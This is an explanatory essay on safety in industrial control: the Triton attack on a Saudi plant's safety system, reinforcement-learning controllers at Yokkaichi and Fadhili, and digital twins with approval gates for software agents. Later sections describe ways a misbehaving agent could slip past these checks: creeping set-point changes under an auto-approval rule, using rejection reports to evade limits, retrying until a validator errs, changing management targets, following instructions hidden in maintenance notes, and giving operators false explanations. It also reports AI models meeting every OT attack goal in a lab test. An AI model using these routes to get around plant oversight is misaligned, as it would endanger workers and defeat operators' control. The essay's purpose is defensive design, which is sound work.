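Disabling the SIS would not have caused an accident by itself. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes a US agency's observation that safety systems do not directly control the process, so a process that is working correctly continues as before. An accident would also require something to push the process past its limits. The intruders could probably have done this, because they had also broken into the ordinary control system.

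### Why nobody recognised the attack in June

The June shutdown happened on a Saturday evening during Ramadan, when few staff were at the plant, and everything else seemed to be working. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that Gutmanis criticized the inquiry for covering mechanical and engineering causes but not cybersecurity. Plant staff concluded that the controller had malfunctioned, and they restarted the plant.

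Gutmanis and E&E News describe Schneider Electric specialists helping to examine the controller in June, but the company told Dark Reading that it was not on site. By its account, the plant removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could test only whether they worked. It found no fault and sent them back.

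Accounts of the site visit differ, but once the memory was gone, laboratory tests were unlikely to reveal an intruder. The remaining evidence was on the plant's network and engineering computers. The engineering department is usually responsible for safety controllers, and security staff may never hear that one has tripped. Gutmanis said the intruders ran their software several more times before August.

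After the August shutdown, engineers searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the business network and the engineering computers. But Schneider's technicians at first mistook the malware for everyday plant software, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*.

The intruders remained after they were discovered. When the plant changed its passwords and added a second login step, they intercepted the new login codes. The indictment alleges that they later searched the company's business records for information on how it had responded to the shutdown. A plant that plans to stop a rogue agent by revoking its accounts could face a similar problem if the agent can already reach the system that issues accounts.

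### Changes in engineering practice

The people with radios at Natanz provided an improvised independent measurement. A plant can get one more cheaply from a sensor that has its own wiring and display and shares no controller or network with the ordinary sensor. On the heated tank, a dial thermometer on the vessel would be enough if somebody reads it. If an operator compares it with the screen once every eight hours, a false reading lasts four hours on average before anyone can notice, which is far too long for a fast chemical reaction. An automatic comparison is quicker, but the device that makes it must also be out of the intruder's reach.

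Eurasia Review applies the same idea to product quality. If a compromised interface can both change a machine's setting and certify that it never changed, its records are unreliable, and the factory may have to measure the finished parts again.

Schneider advises keeping controllers in locked cabinets, never leaving their key switches in "program", and removing the keys. The Canadian alert passed on this advice. Operators' screens should also show an alarm whenever a switch is in that position. The alarm helps if someone forgets to turn the switch back, but an intruder who controls the screens might hide it, and operators may ignore it if it is always on. Having someone check the keys at the cabinets once a day would avoid both problems. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection with little or no software, such as relay-based logic and pressure relief valves.

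The alert calls for an isolated safety network and for programming computers that never connect to any other network, which is stricter than many plants would like. People can still carry malware into an isolated network, as they did with Stuxnet, so the alert also tells plants to scan removable drives before use.

Some of these measures are mandatory in some places. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required a security risk assessment of the SIS before Triton was discovered, but a standard binds a plant only where a law, regulator or contract relies on it. The US Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline operators to separate their business and control networks in response to the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, not Triton. The instructions about the key are manufacturer's advice with official backing.

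More recent official advice assumes that separation will sometimes fail. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes US National Security Agency guidance that plants should assume an intruder may already be inside and keep verifying users, devices and communications. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology lists bypassing safety processes as a risk.

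Treating an unexplained trip as evidence is cheaper than rebuilding a network, and it might have prevented the August shutdown. Suppose that one safety-controller trip in a hundred is due to an intruder. The laboratory finds no hardware fault in any of those cases, and it also finds none in 20% of ordinary malfunctions. These figures are illustrative. After a clean laboratory result, the chance of an intruder is:

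0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05

The clean result raised the chance from one in a hundred to about one in twenty. That was a reason to search the engineering computers, but the plant in effect took the result as grounds to restart. Petro Rabigh had annual sales of more than $9 billion, so a few days of searching would have cost much less than another week's outage.

Jeffries and colleagues advise plants to train operators to consider a cyberattack as a possible cause of system faults, and to arrange outside help in advance. Plants should also copy a controller's memory before disconnecting it, where this is safe. Legal duties to report incidents, such as those in the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, help less at this stage, because staff who blame a faulty part don't know there is a cyber incident to report.

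Intruders may also need less time and expertise than they did in 2017. In laboratory tests that Booz Allen Hamilton published on 6 October 2026, AI models reached all eight goals set for them against industrial equipment, with people approving every physical action, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). The company chose the goals and did not name the models. Independent researchers would have to repeat the tests to show how far the results apply to working plants.

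## Self-learning controllers in working plants

The AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory reached industrial equipment as intruders. A few companies have deliberately let AI operate real equipment, and they set up stop points before handing over control. Each of their controllers only reads a fixed set of sensors and adjusts certain valves, fans or pumps.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

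Cooling a data centre uses a lot of electricity. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Two years later, Google let the program change the settings itself while operators supervised, as Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

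Every five minutes the program took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then picked the combination that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. ITWeb, quoting the announcement, reports that the data centre's local control system verified the actions it received.

People often describe Google's controller as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the scores they receive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because Google may have used predictive control, which forecasts the effect of each option and picks the best. The survey does count later trials in two commercial buildings, which Mankowitz (2022) describes in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The controller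 in those trials left a margin for errors in its predictions, and the existing controller took over if no safe action remained.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned at the time by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and sudden rain could upset the balance. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article was produced with support from Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied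 the AI.

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, so engineers had to express the operators' two aims as a single score. A simple version, with invented numbers, might be:

score = −2 × |level − 50| − 3 × steam

The level is in percent and the steam in tonnes an hour. A level of 50% with 10 tonnes of steam scores −30, while 53% with 7 tonnes scores −27, so the program would learn to let the level drift to save steam. If the engineers doubled the weight on the level, the second option would score −33 and the program would learn to hold the level at 50%. In a statement from Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed the method with the company, calls the design of this score the key to reinforcement learning.

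The program learned on a simulator of the plant, where its mistakes did no damage. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers then ran the trained program on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then on live data, where experienced operators judged its instructions. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, reports that at this advisory stage the program's output had to stay within a range that was safe for the equipment, and that interlocks and alarms worked independently of it.

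The engineers then connected the AI to the valves, and it ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS says that nobody had to take over and that no product fell below specification. Instead of making about 3,360 adjustments in that time, at one every 15 minutes, the operators were on the loop, supervising the AI.

Some operators were uncomfortable with the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had a working stop but seem to have wanted permission to use it, like the manager of the Claymore platform during the Piper Alpha fire. A stop-work policy that covered the AI might prevent such calls.

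ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. The model seems to have learned in the simulator, not in the running plant. The companies' accounts differ on whether it changed. According to the 2023 statement, the same model could remain in use after a maintenance shutdown, but according to the later account, a new version began work in April 2022, after that shutdown. The difference matters for safety because engineers should repeat at least some of the checks when a model changes.

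### Fadhili, Evonik and the claimed savings

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a unit in which amine, a liquid chemical, absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. Steam then drives these gases out of the amine so the plant can reuse it. The project began in a simulator, and engineers introduced the controllers to one part of the unit at a time. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the plant's existing safety functions and interlocks stayed fully in place. Yokogawa calls the controllers "AI agents", but they use the same reinforcement-learning method as the controller at Yokkaichi, and nothing suggests that they are built on language models.

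The German chemical company Evonik uses AI models trained on more than a million simulation results to recommend operating conditions within seconds at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing, operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, so it may move from advice to automatic control, as Google did.

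| Where | Who changes the settings | Reported saving | Who reports it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yokkaichi | The AI | About 40% less steam | Yokogawa and ENEOS |
| Fadhili | The AI | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity | Yokogawa, as initial results |
| Evonik's 1-butene distillation | Operators | 6% less steam a day on average | Evonik's researchers |
| Two commercial buildings | The AI | About 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and their partner Trane |

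The table's steam savings of 40% with AI control and 6% with AI advice are not directly comparable. The 40% is a share of the steam that the column needed to maintain its liquid level under manual control. If that were a tenth of the plant's steam, the plant would save 4%. Evonik's researchers write only that the 6% was associated with an operator dashboard introduced in late 2024, so other changes may explain part of it. Every figure comes from a company that made or bought the system. The building trials provide the most convincing evidence of savings because they compared the AI with the existing controls in live tests, but they were experiments, not years of routine use.

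The safety record is also too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. If a system runs for a time *t* without a failure, and failures occur at a constant rate, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*t*. At that confidence level, the 35-day trial showed only that failures would occur less often than once every 12 days. Four years without trouble lower that limit to about once every 16 months. Assuming one dangerous failure in ten years, as for the reactor's cooling control, would require about 30 trouble-free years. The case for running the AI at Yokkaichi therefore has to rest on the protections around it. Sakura makes much the same point, saying that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

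### Taking control back from the AI

At both Yokogawa sites, the AI works through the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and operator screens that runs the ordinary control loops. The DCS is the natural place for the AI's stop points, where a fault in the AI's own software can't disable them. ENEOS mentions rule-based limits and a way for operators to stop the AI, but neither company has published the details. The numbers below are illustrative and follow common engineering practice.

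Each valve has a mode setting. In AI mode, the DCS passes the AI's output to the valve. When an operator switches to manual, the DCS ignores that output and the operator sets the valve's position. The AI may go on calculating, but it can no longer move the valve. Some controllers also change mode by themselves. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, for a field instrument with a built-in controller, describes an option that switches the controller to manual when the input signal is bad. This protection works only if engineers have selected the option beforehand.

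The DCS can also limit the AI's commands. Suppose it keeps a valve between 30% and 60% open and lets it move by at most 2 percentage points a minute. If the valve is at 40% and a faulty AI sends 100%, the valve takes ten minutes to reach 60% and stops there, which gives an operator time to notice.

Limits on single valves miss dangerous combinations. The most heat the AI may supply and the least liquid it may let in could each be acceptable alone, but together they might boil a heater dry. The limits also don't help much if a sensor is wrong. With a level transmitter like the one at Texas City, the AI would adjust its valves to hold a false level. The Japanese government document describes a further check for a different ENEOS project, where the system should indicate when conditions fall outside its training range. Operators could then take over before the AI had to handle those conditions.

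A heartbeat detects when the AI stops working altogether, for example because of a crashed computer or a cut cable. The AI's program adds one to a counter every second, and if the DCS receives no new count for ten seconds, it takes the valves out of AI mode. The heartbeat doesn't detect bad decisions, because a program can keep counting while it makes them. The program that calculates the valve positions should also produce the heartbeat, since a separate program might go on counting after the calculation has frozen.

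On many loops, a conventional controller takes over after a fallback. At Yokkaichi, no conventional controller had managed those two valves, so a fallback presumably means that an operator adjusts them every 15 minutes again. In four years the AI has taken over about 140,000 of these adjustments, so an operator who joined in 2022 may have little practice at making them, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

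The handover must also not disturb the process. Suppose an AI has been controlling the steam valve on the heated tank. The valve is 45% open, and the liquid is at 79 °C with a set point of 80 °C. The PLC's simple rule would give:

30% + 5% × (80 − 79) = 35%

If the PLC took over with this rule, the valve would jump from 45% to 35%, which in a distillation column could upset the level that the AI had been holding steady. Engineers avoid this by making the idle PLC track the valve's real position. While the AI controls the valve, the PLC keeps replacing the 30% in its rule with whatever number makes its output match the valve's position. Here that number is 40%, because 40% + 5% = 45%. When the PLC takes over, the valve stays where it is, and the PLC then corrects it gradually.

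A smooth transfer is the wrong response when the AI has already created a hazard, because the conventional controller would start from the AI's bad valve position and correct it slowly. The interlocks and automatic shutdown must therefore override the tracking and drive the valve straight to its safe position.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

In December 2025, CISA published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology with Australian and other allied agencies. Much of it resembles what ENEOS had already done. It advises plants to test AI away from production first, to keep a way of returning to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds in advance for switching back. At a column like Yokkaichi's, where the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, the plant might leave AI mode if the level stays more than 8% off for five minutes. A second threshold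 could cover steam use, because a model may gradually become less accurate as the plant changes.

The agencies are more cautious than ENEOS about AI control. They advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them. The speed of some controllers supports this concern. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says the company's AI can work in control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice a fault, such a controller could act a thousand times before then.

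Nobody could approve a thousand actions in ten seconds, and even at Yokkaichi an approval every 15 minutes would restore much of the work that the AI removed. As a compromise, the guidance recommends intervention points for AI that is actively changing control logic, the rules by which the equipment runs. These points would be triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. For example, a plant could let the AI work alone during steady running but require an operator's approval when two level sensors disagree or when the column is starting up. This seems sensible, but it works only if the operator is told why the AI has paused and has time to decide.

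Plants should also cover AI failures in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell whether the AI or an operator moved a valve. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

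### From two valves to a general-purpose agent

The Yokkaichi controller is fairly easy to contain because it can only send two numbers. The DCS can check each number against a range without any information about why the AI chose it. A software agent might produce an email, a purchase order or new control code, which can't be checked this way. A digital twin can test some of these actions before they reach the plant, but this is much harder than comparing a number with a limit such as 60%.

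The other stop points are also less effective against a software agent. An operator can take two valves out of AI mode in seconds, while an agent with a dozen tools may have a dozen write paths, some of them outside the plant. A heartbeat would show that the agent was running, but not whether it was following its instructions.

None of the published trials tested a controller that worked against its own limits. Reinforcement learning can exploit a badly designed score, as in the example where the level drifted, but a program that only sets two valve positions cannot edit the limits in the DCS. An agent with an engineer's account might be able to. The four good years at Yokkaichi are therefore weak evidence about such an agent, even if all of ENEOS's claims are true.

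A general-purpose agent could also act through a narrow controller. Yokogawa's vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing that the company wants to link management targets to its cloud-based AI, so that the plant follows management's directives 24 hours a day. If an agent in the business system could change those targets, it could raise the column's target level from 50% to 70% without sending a command to a valve. The controller would then steer the level toward the new target, with both valves within their limits and the heartbeat intact. To prevent this, the plant would need to fix the permitted range of targets in the DCS as well, where the agent could not change it.

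## A factory's digital twin as a checkpoint for software agents

A software agent may propose a new recipe, a different order of jobs or changes to several machines at once, and range checks on single numbers can miss a dangerous combination of values. IIoT World's *The Future of Industrial AI* recommends testing proposals on a computer model of the plant before changing any setting in the control system. How much this protects the plant depends mostly on where the model gets its data and whether the person who approves the result has time to read it.

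### Models, shadows and twins

Companies use the term "digital twin" for anything from a 3D picture of a factory to software that helps run one. Kritzinger and colleagues, in *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (2018), proposed a stricter vocabulary based on which way data flows automatically:

| | From plant to computer | From computer to plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital model | By hand | By hand |
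| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic |

If an engineer types yesterday's temperatures into a simulation of the heated tank, the simulation is a digital model. If the readings arrive automatically, it is a digital shadow. If it also has a write path, meaning it can change the tank's set point automatically, it is a digital twin in the strict sense.

ISO 23247, the international standard for digital twins in manufacturing, defines a twin more loosely, as a fit-for-purpose digital representation of something observable in the factory, such as a machine, a material or a process, with synchronisation between the two. This definition seems to cover many digital shadows as well. Engineers at a plant that has bought a "digital twin" therefore need to check whether it has a write path.

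The standard's architecture has four separate parts: the physical equipment, a layer that collects data and controls devices, the twin, and the people and programs that use the twin. An agent is one of the users, so in this design its commands have to pass through the twin and the device-control layer before they reach a machine. Engineers can also set that layer to let readings up and block commands coming down. But they can just as easily give the agent a route to the machines that bypasses the layer.

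Researchers at Örebro University in Sweden have built a system that combines robots, digital twins and software agents that handle scheduling, maintenance and energy use, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *AI-system kan göra industrin mer effektiv och hållbar*. The twins allow changes to be tried virtually first. In tests in robotic assembly cells, energy use fell by 28%, production time by about 24%, errors by over 65% and downtime by more than half. These figures measure efficiency, not how often a twin stopped a harmful change. The researchers plan larger trials.

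A digital twin could catch an agent's unsafe plan before the factory carries it out. Suppose an agent in a robot cell wants to swap two jobs so that the robot changes its gripper less often. Every movement in both jobs is within the robot's limits, so checking each movement separately would not reveal a problem. But when the twin runs the jobs in the new order, the arm reaches the turntable while the table is still turning.

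### One change, from proposal to result

The tank with two reacting chemicals is a better place to follow a change in detail, because the danger is easy to calculate. An agent in the scheduling system wants to raise the temperature from 80 °C to 88 °C so that the batch finishes sooner. In a carefully designed plant, the proposal would go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Stop points |
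| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | The agent submits a request for 88 °C | The request system refuses settings outside the agent's permissions. Staff can suspend the agent's account. |
| Simulation | The twin starts from the latest readings and runs the batch at 88 °C | The request lapses if the twin is down or its data are old |
| Rules | A simple program compares the simulated result with fixed limits | A broken limit means rejection |
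| Approval | The shift engineer sees the request, the prediction and the safety margin | She can reject the request or let it expire |
| Write | A gateway opens the write path, sends 88 to the PLC and closes the path again | The gateway refuses any value she did not approve. The PLC refuses values outside its own range. |
| Comparison | A program compares the tank's readings with the prediction | A large difference blocks further changes and calls the engineer |

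As before, the reaction doubles its speed with every 10 °C and the cooling water is at 20 °C. Suppose the reaction releases at most 60 kW at 80 °C, and the jacket can remove up to 2 kW for each degree of difference between the liquid and the water. For 88 °C, the twin calculates:

heat released = 60 × 2^(8/10) ≈ 104 kW

heat the jacket can remove = 2 × (88 − 20) = 136 kW

If the rule requires at least 25% more cooling than heat, the request passes, because the jacket has about 30% to spare. A request for 90 °C would fail, because the heat output would be 120 kW and the cooling capacity 140 kW, a margin of only 17%. A fixed temperature limit could also reject 90 °C, but engineers would have to set it low enough for the most dangerous recipe. The twin can calculate the margin for each recipe.

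The engineer may know things that are missing from the twin. For example, the cooling pump may have sounded rough all morning, or a colleague may be about to start a second tank that draws on the same cooling water. This knowledge is the best reason to have a person at this step, since she is unlikely to calculate better than the twin.

The write step needs the most care. *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), a set of ten "laws" proposed by a working group of the industry's Digital Twin Consortium, would permit no direct path from an agent to an actuator. The agent submits a plan, and a separate layer decides what to carry out. For the tank, this means the agent never holds a password for the PLC. The gateway should send the number the engineer approved rather than reread it from the agent's file, which may have changed since. It should also check that the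 twin's assumptions still hold, because the stirrer, for example, could have stopped while the request was waiting for approval.

The interlocks and the automatic shutdown system are outside this sequence and can act at any point in it.

### Pausing the twin

If the engineer becomes suspicious after the change and pauses the twin, the tank stays at 88 °C because the PLC still holds that value. The same would happen if she ended the agent. The twin only runs calculations alongside the plant, so pausing it doesn't stop the plant.

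Pausing the twin can even remove protection. If the gateway treats a missing response from the twin as "no objection", the agent's next request will go through unchecked. The gateway should therefore refuse requests when the twin doesn't respond. The crew then needs a separate way to change settings by hand, because otherwise a crashed twin would also block the correction that makes the tank safe.

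Some plants may need the twin to keep running. A twin of a timber kiln could estimate the moisture deep inside the boards, which is hard to measure continuously. The kiln's controller could use that estimate to decide when to stop drying. If the twin stopped and its estimate stayed at 18%, the controller might keep drying until the wood cracked. An assembly cell that receives each job from its twin would probably do something less harmful, such as finishing the current job and waiting. Before an agent misbehaves, staff can find out what depends on the twin by pausing the twin during a quiet period, with someone ready to take over.

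### Experiments with agents and twins

Most research so far is about whether agents can do useful work through a twin. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a University of Stuttgart dissertation, Xia (2026) puts the twin in a layer between the agents and the equipment. The twin gives the agent a description of the system and its current state, along with functions the agent can call. The agent replies in a fixed format that ordinary software can turn into a command.

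The set of functions is itself a stop point. If it contains no function for changing a temperature limit, the agent can't change the limit through the twin, however it words its reply. The agent's input is less well protected. Xia's design treats the prompt template as instructions and the plant's description as data, but combines both into one text for the language model. A sentence hidden in a machine's maintenance notes could therefore influence the agent as if it were an instruction.

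Xia developed the design through five peer-reviewed studies, with case studies and prototypes, and reports that the systems could carry out most tasks and issued largely correct commands. Xia's stated limitations are the need for precise digital representations, the computing power that language models require, and the continued need for people in safety-critical conditions. The results are encouraging for a factory that wants flexible automation, but because the evaluation covered task completion and command correctness, it is only indirect evidence about whether a twin would stop a harmful command.

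*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes in more detail what happens after a rejection. In its framework, one agent monitors the plant and another proposes an action. A twin simulates the action, and a validator checks the result against rules. If the validator rejects the action, another agent rewrites the request to explain which limit was broken, and the proposing agent tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, control passes to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

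In their first test, Vyas and Mercangöz treated recovery from a fault as finding a route on a map. The map, which engineers call a finite state machine, lists the states a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them, such as from "overheated" to "cooling" to "idle". They generated 180 random maps with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 permitted moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini found a valid route on every map within five retries, and open-source models did worse.

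In the second test, the framework controlled a small laboratory device with two heaters and the device's twin. The framework had to hold a target average temperature while a lasting disturbance affected the heaters unequally. It performed about as well as a conventional controller, and the experiment showed that the retries were critical to this. The remaining failures included agents not following instructions and relying on rough approximations of the physics.

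The perfect score in the first test is limited evidence that the validator is reliable. With no failures in 180 maps, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar maps is below about 1 in 60. More importantly, these maps were complete, so the validator always had the right answer to check a route against. A real plant's list of states and permitted moves is likely to have gaps, and a validator that relies on an incomplete list can approve a harmful plan.

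Retries also give a harmful plan more chances to pass. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts 2% of harmful plans. An agent that gets one attempt at a harmful change succeeds 2% of the time. If it gets six attempts and the validator's errors are independent, its chance is:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

The rejection report makes this worse, because explaining which limit was broken can help an agent evade the limit as much as comply with it. A plant can still allow retries if it counts each agent's rejections over a whole day and suspends the agent after, say, ten. Capping retries per request would not work, because the agent could drop the request and submit a slightly different one.

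### When the twin is wrong

Every model leaves things out. If the tank's twin covers heat and cooling but not a toxic by-product that forms above 85 °C, the twin will pass the request for 88 °C, and so will the rules applied to its output.

The plant also changes after engineers have built the model. Suppose scale inside the tank's jacket has cut the heat the jacket can remove from 2 kW per degree to 1.5. At 80 °C the jacket can still remove 90 kW, well above the 60 kW the reaction releases, and the tank runs normally. At 88 °C it can remove only 102 kW of the 104 kW released, so the temperature starts to climb by itself. The twin is still based on a clean jacket, so it has predicted a comfortable margin.

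The comparison after the write would eventually reveal this, but perhaps too late to fix it by putting the set point back to 80 °C. That would make the PLC call for more cooling, and the jacket is already cooling as hard as it can. The crew would need another way to remove heat, such as adding cold solvent. Raising the temperature by 2 °C at a time and comparing after each step would have been safer. Better still, somebody could have noticed the scale before the change, when the jacket was using two thirds of its cooling capacity at 80 °C instead of the half that the twin predicted.

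Late data cause a similar error. If readings reach the twin ten minutes late and the tank is warming by 0.5 °C a minute, the simulation starts with the tank 5 °C too cool. Each reading should therefore include the time it was taken, and the twin should not run simulations from old readings.

A bad sensor is harder to catch because the PLC, the twin and the engineer can all depend on it. Suppose the tank's thermometer reads 4 °C too low. After the change, the PLC holds the reading at 88 °C while the liquid is at 92 °C. At that temperature the reaction releases about 138 kW, and even a clean jacket can remove only 144 kW, which leaves almost no margin. The twin takes its starting temperature from the same thermometer and predicts 88 °C. The engineer also sees 88 °C on her screen, so the comparison shows an excellent match.

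A good twin could still help here if it also had readings from the cooling water, because the water would carry away a third more heat than a tank at 88 °C should produce. However, many twins adjust their models to fit incoming data. Such a twin might account for the extra heat by slightly raising its estimate of the reaction rate, which would hide the discrepancy.

Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE tested how AI agents deal with a humidity sensor that gradually starts to give false values. According to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se, the agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. None of the tested models identified the sensor fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

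Sensor drift is hard to spot in a process under automatic control. Suppose a kiln should be at 60% humidity, and its sensor starts to read too high, by an extra 0.1 percentage points each hour. The controller responds by drying the air, so the humidity chart stays flat at 60% while the real humidity falls. After four days it is about 50%, and the wood is drying too fast. The signs are elsewhere, such as in vents that are open wider than usual or timber that is losing weight too quickly.

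Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, told etn.se that an agent's usefulness depends on what its tools let it see, and its danger on what they let it do. RISE is working on ways to attach context to industrial data, including what a sensor measures, where it is, its unit and its plausible values. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. This context should help agents catch wrong units and absurd readings. It would not be enough in the earlier kiln example, where 60% is a plausible value.

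The RISE result is a warning, but it does not reliably measure how well models perform the task. etn.se's account omits the models' names and the number of runs, and RISE does not seem to have published its own report of the test. Stronger models, or the same ones with access to the vents and the timber's weight, might do better. The work is part of a project called OTTO. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), a page from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, lists SEK 11.8 million in public funding for the project and an end date of April 2029, so fuller results may follow.

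ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, advises engineers to check a digital twin against past failures and live data before relying on it, and includes sensor drift among the scenarios to simulate. Plants could already use the same simulations to test a software agent. If the agent fails to detect a drifting sensor in the twin, engineers know not to rely on it to catch that fault.

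### 144 seconds for each decision

The engineer who approves the changes is supposed to catch what the twin and the rules miss. How well she can do this depends on how many requests she gets. If agents send her 200 in an eight-hour shift, she has:

(8 × 3,600) / 200 = 144 seconds for each

That assumes she takes no breaks and has no other work. If alarms, phone calls and the shift handover take up a quarter of her time, she has 108 seconds per request. That is enough to read it and look at the predicted temperature, but probably not to walk to the tank, ask a colleague about the pump or compare the cooling flow with last week's.

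Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. Even with no other work, she can check only 96 of the 200 requests and has to accept or reject the other 104 without a proper check. If she accepts them, and 1% of the requests that reach her are harmful, about one harmful change gets through per shift, or more than a thousand a year at a plant with three shifts a day. She may not notice that her checking has become superficial, because nearly everything she approves turns out fine and automation bias leads her to trust the twin's green tick more than she should.

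The obvious solution is a rule that approves small changes automatically. If it handles 170 of the 200 requests, she has 16 minutes for each of the other 30. But if the rule permits any change of up to 1 °C, an agent can take the tank from 80 °C to 88 °C in eight steps without human approval. It might do this without trying to evade the rule, if it finds after each step that a slightly warmer tank would be slightly faster. The rule should therefore measure each change from a fixed reference, such as the recipe's 80 °C, and not from the latest setting.

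A plant can also limit the number of requests. If each agent may submit only ten a shift, it has to leave out the trivial ones. A supervisor could test the approvals by occasionally inserting a request known to be bad, with the write path blocked so that it can't do any harm. The plant should do this before it relies on an engineer's approvals. An engineer who approves three out of ten bad requests needs fewer requests or better information.

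### Recommend first, control later

In 2026, the companies selling industrial agents mostly promise that people will have the final say at first. Sight Machine (2026), an American software company, said in April that its agents start by analysing and recommending, and that manufacturers can let them control specific settings directly as they prove reliable. In June, it described its new platform as one where agents propose and the plant's process experts approve.

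The Finnish start-up Rotomate, whose agents diagnose machine faults, is more cautious. Its chief executive says in etn.fi's *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri* that a person always confirms the final decision, and that letting AI start physical maintenance work is not a short-term goal. But he expects that later versions might order spare parts and update maintenance calendars automatically. A twin of the machinery would probably not check these orders and calendar changes, even though a cancelled repair can matter as much as a wrong set point.

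Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) announced industrial AI agents in October. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that the agents are meant to "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, while staff keep control of critical decisions. How much control staff have in practice depends on who decides which decisions are critical.

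All of these are vendors' claims about their own products, and some are close to advertising. For example, *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which says "living digital twins" help plants run more like living systems, is custom content that MIT Technology Review Insights, the magazine's commercial arm, produced with the software company AVEVA. Sources with less commercial interest describe slower progress. The IEEE Computer Society says the move from dashboards to autonomous control is slow, with most deployments still at an early stage. TechTarget cites a 2026 study in which many organisations struggled to verify what agents produce, partly because the same input can lead to different outputs.

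Having an agent recommend changes before it is allowed to make them is a sensible way to start, but a plant can easily misread the results. If operators accept 95% of the agent's recommendations over six months and nothing goes wrong, this shows that the agent and the operators work well together, but not that the agent would be safe alone, because the rejected 5% would then have gone ahead too. Before handing over control of a setting, engineers should work out what each rejected recommendation would have done. The twin is useful for this if it models whatever led the operators to reject them.

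Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's manifesto also deals with taking authority back. Its fifth law makes immediate human override, safe shutdown and a gradual fallback to simpler control non-negotiable. The fallback has five levels:

1. The agent operates normally.
2. The agent has less autonomy, and people supervise it more closely.
3. Only rule-based automation runs.
4. People operate the plant by hand, with advice from the agent.
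5. People have full manual control.

These levels exist because an agent may be in the middle of a task when it is stopped. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* that halting an agent abruptly can leave physical equipment in an undefined or unsafe state. If the agent has opened a drain valve and intends to close it in two minutes, stopping the agent before then leaves the valve open. With a gradual fallback, rule-based automation takes over the valve before the agent loses control of it.

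For a rogue agent, though, some of the levels are in the wrong order. The fourth still lets the agent advise the operators, and an agent that caused the problem may give them a wrong explanation. If they suspect the agent, they should skip to rule-based automation or full manual control and ignore its advice.

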